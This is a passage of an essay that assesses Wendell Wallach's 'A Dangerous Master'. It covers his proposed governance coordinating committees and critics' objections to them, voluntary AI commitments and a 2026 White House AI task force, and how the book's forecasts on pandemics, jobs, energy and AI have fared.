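Bailey, in Reason, calls the committees gatekeepers that would give or refuse everyone else permission to develop and use technologies. He relies on the book's wording, in which they "comprehensively coordinate the development" of a field and oversee its industries. But a GCC could not legally forbid anything. The book says on pages 250–51 that a committee would not function as a regulatory body, and the 2015 article says it should not usurp regulators' authority.

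He also asks whether a committee would have disagreed with the scientific organisations that found genetically modified crops safe. Marchant and Wallach, however, wanted a committee to help people set aside fears that conflict with the evidence and focus on real concerns, such as herbicide resistance and the effects on small farmers.

Thierer is friendlier and would not oppose the committees, though he is unsure how much they would add. He also shares much of Wallach's diagnosis. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), he writes that Congress has failed to keep up with technology and that the agencies it relies on are overwhelmed.

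One of Thierer's questions is how anyone would know which committee was the definitive one. Marchant and Wallach agree that several rival coordinators would defeat the purpose, but they offer no way to choose among them except by reputation, so his objection stands. By 2018 the engineering association IEEE, the World Economic Forum and the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded, were all working on AI governance. Wallach and Marchant acknowledged that such bodies are wary of competitors and would join a GCC only if it offered services they could not provide themselves.

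He also fears that a technology's loudest opponents could gain a "heckler's veto", or that established companies could capture the committee. A veto is the lesser danger, because a committee that does not need consensus can publish a report over one group's protests. Capture is harder to prevent, because Marchant and Wallach expect companies to supply expertise and resources that the committee is likely to need, though mixed funding and a broad steering group would help. In 2024 Wallach complained of "corporate capture" in Washington, where legislators depend on companies for money, and a small committee without secure funding would be no better protected.

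### Enforcement without a regulator

Thierer asked what the penalty would be for ignoring a committee's guidelines. Wallach and Marchant answered in 2018 that other institutions could enforce soft law indirectly.

| Who enforces | How |
|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Treats a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice |
| Courts | Use an industry standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care |
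| Governments and large companies | Buy only from suppliers that meet a standard |
| Insurers | Make compliance a condition of cover |
| Journals | Publish only research that follows a code of conduct |
| Research funders | Make compliance a condition of grants |

Some of these methods of oversight already worked in other fields. After heavy losses over asbestos, insurers increasingly required companies that handled nanomaterials to have a risk management programme.

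Each of these checks has a limit. The FTC route reaches only companies that have made a promise, which rewards those that promise nothing. Courts usually act after someone has been hurt. Journals and funders have little influence over a company that pays for its own research and keeps it secret, or over a self-funded scientist like He Jiankui. Insurers can act before any harm occurs, but the richest companies can afford to go without cover.

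The answer to Thierer also weakens the answer to Bailey. If insurers, funders, journals and government buyers all enforced one committee's code, a developer who rejected it might be unable to work, even though no law prohibited the work. More effective enforcement would therefore bring the committee closer to being the gatekeeper Bailey describes.

Thierer's remaining worry is that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. Wallach and Marchant's solution was to make the committee international.

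### The AI pilot and the lost congress

In 2015 Marchant and Wallach recommended a pilot in AI and robotics or in synthetic biology, where there were few rules and people had not yet taken fixed positions. An AI project called Build Global Infrastructure to Ensure that AI and Robotics are Beneficial began in the spring of 2016. The plan was for a global committee, either within the United Nations or as a new organisation, alongside national and regional committees. The global committee would deal with issues such as autonomous weapons and suggest best practices that poorer countries could adopt. Wallach and Marchant also wanted the global committee to give more of a voice to the Arab world, Africa, and Central and South America.

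The proposed first step was a congress in a relatively neutral country to agree on preliminary guidelines for AI systems whose workings nobody can fully explain. Delegates would decide which systems could be exempt from transparency requirements, what tests risky systems had to pass, and where people should never use opaque systems.

The congress was due to meet a few months after COVID-19 struck, and it shrank to a relatively small event. The global committee never came into being. Apart from the pandemic's disruption, it lacked a settled source of money and authority. Wallach said in 2024 that he could not tell whether the large countries would cooperate, and that American and Chinese officials had supported strong international governance in public but not always in private. The United Nations has since taken up part of the work. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel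 on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### AI oversight in late 2026

The United States now has a soft-governance scheme for AI, but no GCC runs it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

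Marchant and Wallach also wanted voluntary measures to come before law, but in their plan many parties would help shape those measures. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact leaves the companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The White House has also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the director of national intelligence, the FTC chairman, the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among its members. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models. It has also told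 companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. This work is close to the monitoring a GCC would do, but the task force is led by senior officials rather than a neutral broker.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organisation, but argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that nobody will trust them to define safety alone. The article recommends bringing in public-interest groups, government laboratories and companies that use AI, and letting them appeal to a government overseer when the organisation rejects their advice. These changes would make the organisation much more like a GCC.

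Earlier promises show why someone should check whether companies keep them. Seven companies promised in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their commitments and found an average of 52 per cent. The scores were based on what companies had disclosed, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as a broken promise. On Wallach and Marchant's theory, the FTC could pursue companies that break the new promises, but its chairman now helps to lead the task force negotiating with the companies.

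The government also influences the pace of AI, though not as openly as Marchant and Wallach intended. In June 2026, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models (Fortune, 2026). The same month, *Trump's shadow AI policy* (Axios, 2026) described the government intervening case by case, with few published standards. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to other developers, and notes that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

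| Function of a GCC | Who performs it for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Collecting rules and proposals | Public archives such as AGORA, which includes the 2023 commitments |
| Warning of new problems | The task force, relying partly on companies' reports |
| Finding gaps in oversight | The task force, in its 120-day report |
| Scoring compliance | Academics such as Wang; soon, auditors whom the companies hire |
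| Drafting codes and standards | Companies and standards bodies |
| Bringing the parties together | The Partnership on AI and the UN dialogue, in part |
| Changing the pace of development | The US government, case by case |
| Reconciling codes with one another and with the law | Nobody |
| Acting as a source that all sides trust | Nobody |

The council to compare technologies has only a partial counterpart. *Making Space for Technology Governance*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, discusses a National Academy of Medicine committee that tried to anticipate the social effects of several emerging technologies before they were widely used.

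A governance coordinating committee (GCC) tries its options in order, and the last step is deciding when voluntary measures have failed. Nguyen expects the task force to consider whether the companies' standards need legal backing. If the task force's 120 days run from its first meeting on 15 October, its report is due around 12 February 2027. That is less than two weeks after the deadline for the standards, and perhaps before any auditor has finished.

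## How was the book reviewed, and how have its forecasts fared?

Most reviewers liked *A Dangerous Master*. Thierer and Bailey objected most to its politics. Thierer still admired the book, but Bailey thought its whole case failed.

Publishers Weekly called the book a "thoughtful polemic" and an "astute analysis". The reviewer seemed less excited by the remedies in the "obligatory how-to-fix-it conclusion", and expected readers to finish with the uneasy feeling "that the barn door seems stuck open". The publisher's page for the book quotes Kirkus Reviews, which judged it "a well-mounted argument that deserves wide consideration", and Nature, whose reviewer called it a "magisterial study". Publishers choose flattering lines, so these two quotations may leave out any reservations the reviewers had.

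The reviewer for Ars Technica was more alarmed than Wallach. The reviewer argued that people must settle how much risk to accept while a technology still seems unreal, "because once it is real, it is too late". That is the pessimistic half of the Collingridge dilemma, which Wallach rejects. The reviewer also wanted some idea, before a self-driving car killed someone, of who would be accountable. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had no say in how the car worked. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

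Pauwels largely agreed with Wallach. In Issues in Science and Technology she endorsed his call for public deliberation and welcomed his criticism of scientists' "boosterism", though she noticed "a whiff of science fiction" in his prose. She disagreed with him mainly about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Wallach thinks its supporters treat human nature as a machine to upgrade or a disease to cure. Pauwels found his view of the debate "unduly Manichean", or too black and white. She shared his dislike of reducing people to their biology, but for a more practical reason. She argued that talk of better genes distracts from the effects of poverty, neighbourhood and access to doctors. She also pointed out that Wallach does not specify what would qualify someone as one of the "accomplished elders" who would lead his committees.

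Thierer complained that the book asks too many questions and offers too few answers. In his Technology Liberation Front review, he put the number of questions "well into the hundreds" and said that many paragraphs consist only of questions. He conceded that most have no simple answer, and wrote that everyone who studies innovation policy, on either side and himself included, had done a poor job of specifying when precaution is warranted. A book meant to prepare readers for a debate can reasonably ask more than it answers, but Wallach also proposes new institutions, and their staff would need criteria for when to take precautions.

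Scholars have used the book in teaching. Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, asked students in his 2021 slides to note how much the landscape had changed in just six years.

Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, declared his bias at the start, saying he thinks technological progress is "going way too slowly". He objected especially to Wallach's question whether individual freedom gives a small minority the right to force a radical restructuring of human existence on everyone else. Bailey replied that people mostly chose electricity, cars and factory-made clothes for themselves, and that fearful defenders of the status quo should not have a veto. This is a good answer for a drug that affects only the person who takes it, but a weaker one for technologies that change what everyone else must do, as the car did for people in places where buses and shops then disappeared.

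### Bailey's factual charges

Bailey also accused Wallach of getting his examples wrong. Two of these charges, about health and the environment, are harder to settle than Bailey suggests.

Wallach cited a German finding that leukaemia was twice as common among children under five who lived within 5 kilometres of a nuclear plant. Bailey complained that Wallach had ignored a French study, begun in response to the German finding, "which found no such correlation".

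*Leukaemia in young children living in the vicinity of German nuclear power plants* (2008), by Peter Kaatsch and colleagues, compared 593 children who had developed leukaemia between 1980 and 2003 with 1,766 matched children. The researchers measured the distance from each child's home to the nearest plant to within about 25 metres. The odds of living within 5 kilometres of a plant were 2.19 times as high for the children with leukaemia. Wallach therefore reported the result correctly, but it rests on few cases. Inter Press Service reported 37 cases near the plants, compared with an average of 17 for groups of similar size. The excess was about 20 cases in 24 years, or less than one a year. The researchers knew of no relevant accidents, wrote that current knowledge of radiation would not predict such a result, and left it unexplained.

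French researchers replied the same year in *Childhood leukaemia incidence below the age of 5 years near French nuclear power plants*. They used unpublished figures from an earlier study and found no excess of leukaemia. But a larger French study, *Childhood leukemia around French nuclear power plants* (2012), compared 2,753 children with leukaemia to 30,000 without it and found nearly the same association as the Germans had.

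| Study | Children | Cases within 5 km | Risk ratio or odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, 2008 | Under 5, 1980–2003 | 37 | 2.19 (lower limit 1.51) |
| French, 2008 | Under 5, 1990–1998 | 5 | 0.96 (0.31–2.24) |
| French, 2012 | Under 15, 2002–2007 | 14 | 1.9 (1.0–3.3) |

Bailey's description fits the 2008 reply but not the 2012 study, which appeared three years before Wallach's book. Even the 2008 reply could not exclude the German result, since its interval extends to 2.24. The 2012 study still gives reason to doubt that radiation is the cause. When the researchers sorted children by the estimated dose to their bone marrow from the plants' gases, instead of by distance, the association disappeared. They also found no excess over the whole period from 1990 to 2007. Wallach should have mentioned the conflicting evidence and the lack of an explanation, and Bailey should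 not have implied that the French had settled the matter.

Wallach wrote that fracking, which forces fluid into rock under high pressure to release oil and gas, had "led to groundwater contamination". Bailey called this misleading, saying the contamination came from defective well casings and not from "fracking itself". The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in its final assessment, published in December 2016, that fracking activities can affect drinking water in some circumstances. It listed several routes besides leaky wells: spills, waste water in unlined pits, and injection directly into underground drinking water. At Killdeer, North Dakota, a casing burst during fracturing, and the fluid reached an aquifer.

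Bailey's distinction works only if "fracking" means just the cracking of deep rock, not the company's other work at the site. The distinction is still useful to a regulator, since better wells and lined pits would prevent much of the harm without a ban. Wallach's sentence is accurate but doesn't indicate how often contamination happens, which the EPA could not say either. The agency's 2015 draft reported no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts", but it dropped that finding after its scientific advisers said the data did not adequately support it.

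Bailey makes a stronger point about eucalyptus trees, which settlers brought to California in the 1850s. Wallach used them as a warning about releasing new organisms, writing that the eucalyptus forests do not support many native animals. Bailey cited a 2002 paper by the biologist Dov Sax, who found almost as many species there as in native woodland, though different ones. The trees did change which species live where, so they are still an example of an irreversible release, but a much milder one than Wallach described.

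### The twenty-year prediction

Wallach forecast a dramatic increase in technology-related harm by 2035. The forecast period passed its halfway point in June 2025, and whether the forecast has been accurate so far depends on what one counts as technology-related harm.

The strongest numerical support for Wallach's forecasts comes from cybercrime. Americans reported losses of about $1.1 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2015 and $16.6 billion in 2024. Inflation and more diligent reporting explain some of that rise, but they could hardly account for a fifteenfold increase. There have also been failures of the kind he described. Flight-control software that relied on a single sensor contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers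 and grounded flights around the world.

A list of accidents cannot show a trend, though, and someone could compile an equally grim list for the decade before 2015, including Fukushima and the financial crisis. Nuclear power has had no accident on Fukushima's scale since. Whoever scores the prediction in 2035 will have to choose a baseline, decide whether to count harm per person or in total, and decide how large a part a technology must play in a harm for it to count. Wallach's categories make scoring harder, because "social disruptions" and "personal tragedies" have no common unit. And since he hoped to provoke action that would prove him wrong, his admirers could treat a failed prediction as a success too.

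Life expectancy since 2015 gives modest support to Bailey's counter-argument that risk-taking has made lives longer and healthier. In the United States it was just under 79 years in 2015, fell to 76.4 in 2021 and recovered to a record 79.0 in 2024. But life expectancy reflects technology's benefits as well as its harms, and Wallach forecast only the harms. If cars killed more people in a year when new medicines saved even more, life expectancy could still rise.

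Bailey also gives risk-taking too much credit when he concludes that the governance of innovation is "the truly dangerous master". Wallach remarked in his 2024 Carnegie Council interview that industrial cities took perhaps a hundred years to build proper sanitation, and governments did most of that work. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles in 1966, when Congress created federal car-safety standards, to about 1.2 in 2024. The rate had also been falling for decades before 1966, so neither regulators nor engineers deserve all the credit.

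Wallach made one forecast with a number and a date in the launch talk. He said that American health spending, then 17 per cent of GDP, would reach 20 per cent by the end of the decade. In 2019 the share was still below 18 per cent. It came close to 20 per cent in 2020, but only because COVID-19 raised spending and shrank the economy. By 2024 it was back to about 18 per cent.

### Pandemics

In 2015 Wallach cited flu as an example of an inflection point that people had used well. After outbreaks of bird flu and swine flu, health authorities improved communication and built systems to catch a pandemic early. He said these measures had significantly lowered the chance of another disaster like the 1918 flu, which by his figures killed 3 to 5 per cent of the world's population, and had improved the world's ability to respond over the coming decades.

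Less than five years later, COVID-19 spread around the world. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 per cent of humanity. The disease was caused by a coronavirus and was far less deadly than the 1918 flu, so the pandemic does not strictly refute what Wallach said about flu, but it counts heavily against his confidence in pandemic preparations. The plans and laboratories that countries had on paper were a poor guide to how their governments would behave. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first of 195 countries for readiness in October 2019, and more than a million Americans then died of the disease.

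Wallach wrote in the new preface that the book had "anticipated a worldwide pandemic", though he had not known when it would come. He did not mention the reassurance he had given at the launch. He called messenger RNA vaccines the main contribution of emerging technologies to fighting the pandemic. These vaccines carry instructions for cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. Wallach said that waiting for vaccines made by traditional methods would have led to countless deaths.

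The mRNA vaccines were a great success, but the contrast with older methods is overstated. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech mRNA vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. A week later the United Arab Emirates registered a killed-virus vaccine from the Chinese company Sinopharm, made by a method many decades old. The mRNA vaccine was more effective, at about 95 per cent in its main trial against 78 or 79 per cent for Sinopharm's. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year.

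The rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines supports Wallach's view that oversight should sometimes speed a technology up. Governments paid for doses in advance, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Permissionless innovation had little to do with the speed, since Pfizer still had to test its vaccine on more than 40,000 volunteers before selling it.

### Jobs

Wallach told the launch audience that, by some estimates, computers could take over 47 per cent of existing American jobs. The figure comes from a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could do 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended those judgements to 702. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations with a more than 70 per cent probability of being automated, "perhaps over a decade or two". It is an estimate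 of what technology might be able to do, not a forecast of unemployment. In 2016, three economists writing for the OECD looked at the tasks within each job instead of whole occupations and put the American share at 9 per cent.

So far there has been no mass unemployment. American employers had roughly 16 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2015. Unemployment was a little over 4 per cent in early 2026, lower than when Wallach spoke. Companies are still learning to use AI. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. A quarter of businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026.

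Because daily use is low, it is too early to declare Wallach wrong. There are also signs of harm to particular groups of workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Other economists suspect that higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies explain part of the fall.

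In 2024 Wallach admitted that he had not expected technological unemployment to arrive so dramatically that "writers can no longer make a living". His surprise was reasonable, since in 2015 he had talked mostly about increasingly intelligent robots, but his description goes too far. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that freelancers doing writing and similar work on the website Upwork got about 2 per cent fewer jobs and earned about 5 per cent less in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Models have improved greatly since, so later losses may be larger.

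His second argument does not depend on mass unemployment. He said robots shift income from workers to the owners of capital, so the real problem is a "distribution crisis" that technology makes worse. As evidence, he said that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made $36 billion in profit in 1990 with over a million workers, while Apple, Facebook and Google made over $1 trillion with 137,000. Those sums are market values, not profits. Apple's profit in 2015, a record at the time, was $53 billion. The contrast in the number of workers is real, but the error makes the technology companies look about ten times as profitable as they were.

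### Artificial intelligence

At the launch, Wallach called himself a "friendly skeptic". He deeply doubted that people knew enough about intelligence to build machines equal to humans, let alone superior ones, and said scholars generally expected complexity to prevent easy progress.

In mathematics that expectation has failed badly. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September 2026. The best score fourteen months earlier had been about 5 per cent. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. Physical tasks remain harder. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid, and the best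 succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Wallach wrongly assumed that engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Instead, they trained large networks on vast amounts of data, and abilities emerged that nobody had designed. Researchers still cannot fully explain how these networks work. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. This fits Wallach's general view of complex systems better than it fits his forecast, because he expected complexity to slow AI down, and it has mainly made AI hard to understand.

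In the preface he wrote that ChatGPT can "regurgitate insightful words" but that "there is no sense in which it understands" their depth. His examples of its failures included six non-existent cases that Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, submitted to a federal court after relying on the program. Models still make things up. On one test of factual knowledge in November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's newest model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

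But a system can understand one subject and bluff about another, as people do. Wallach's "no sense" claim is now plainly false if understanding means the ability to use ideas to solve previously unsolved problems. If it means conscious experience of what words mean, neither a proof nor a fabricated court case can settle whether the claim is true. Wallach does not say which meaning he intends, though "depth of meaning" suggests something closer to conscious experience.

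His scepticism has fared better in other areas. He recalled in 2024 that transhumanists at a conference 23 years earlier had expected tiny machines to be repairing cells in people's blood within ten years. Those machines do not exist, and neither do "designer babies" made to order, which he thought unlikely because most traits depend on many interacting genes. He also acknowledged in the preface that there was no clear evidence that releasing a genetically modified organism, one of the dangers the book discusses, had caused a major crisis.

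### The faults Wallach concedes

Wallach's plainest admission in the preface is that the cost of clean energy fell towards that of fossil fuels much faster than he had predicted. He credits government investment and economies of scale. By 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency, 91 per cent of new large-scale renewable capacity produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Wallach had underestimated a benefit, and a cautious policy based on that error would have been costly. Yet the success also owed much to public policy, which Bailey's account of progress leaves out.

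He also conceded that the book did not fully cover "the rise of digital wealth and the inordinate power of tech titans". In the Carnegie Council interview he added that he had written too little about how power and technology intersect, and that the book was "not as good on inclusion as it could be". By inclusion he meant who shares in the benefits and who has a say, especially in poorer countries. He recalled telling officials at a United Nations conference lunch that he did not care how many trillions of dollars AI would add to the world economy unless a significant portion reached the neediest.

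These omissions are more serious than the energy forecast, because the book's remedies depend on companies cooperating with committees that cannot compel them. Wallach considered adding chapters to the new edition but decided they would make it too long, so he kept the original text and added a new preface. He defended this by saying that nearly all of today's problems had been visible to him in 2015, and that well-informed readers had told him the book held up. It does hold up as a list of subjects to worry about, but its judgements of how fast each one would develop are much less reliable. Wallach expected AI and solar power to develop more slowly than they have, and he was too hopeful about pandemic defences.
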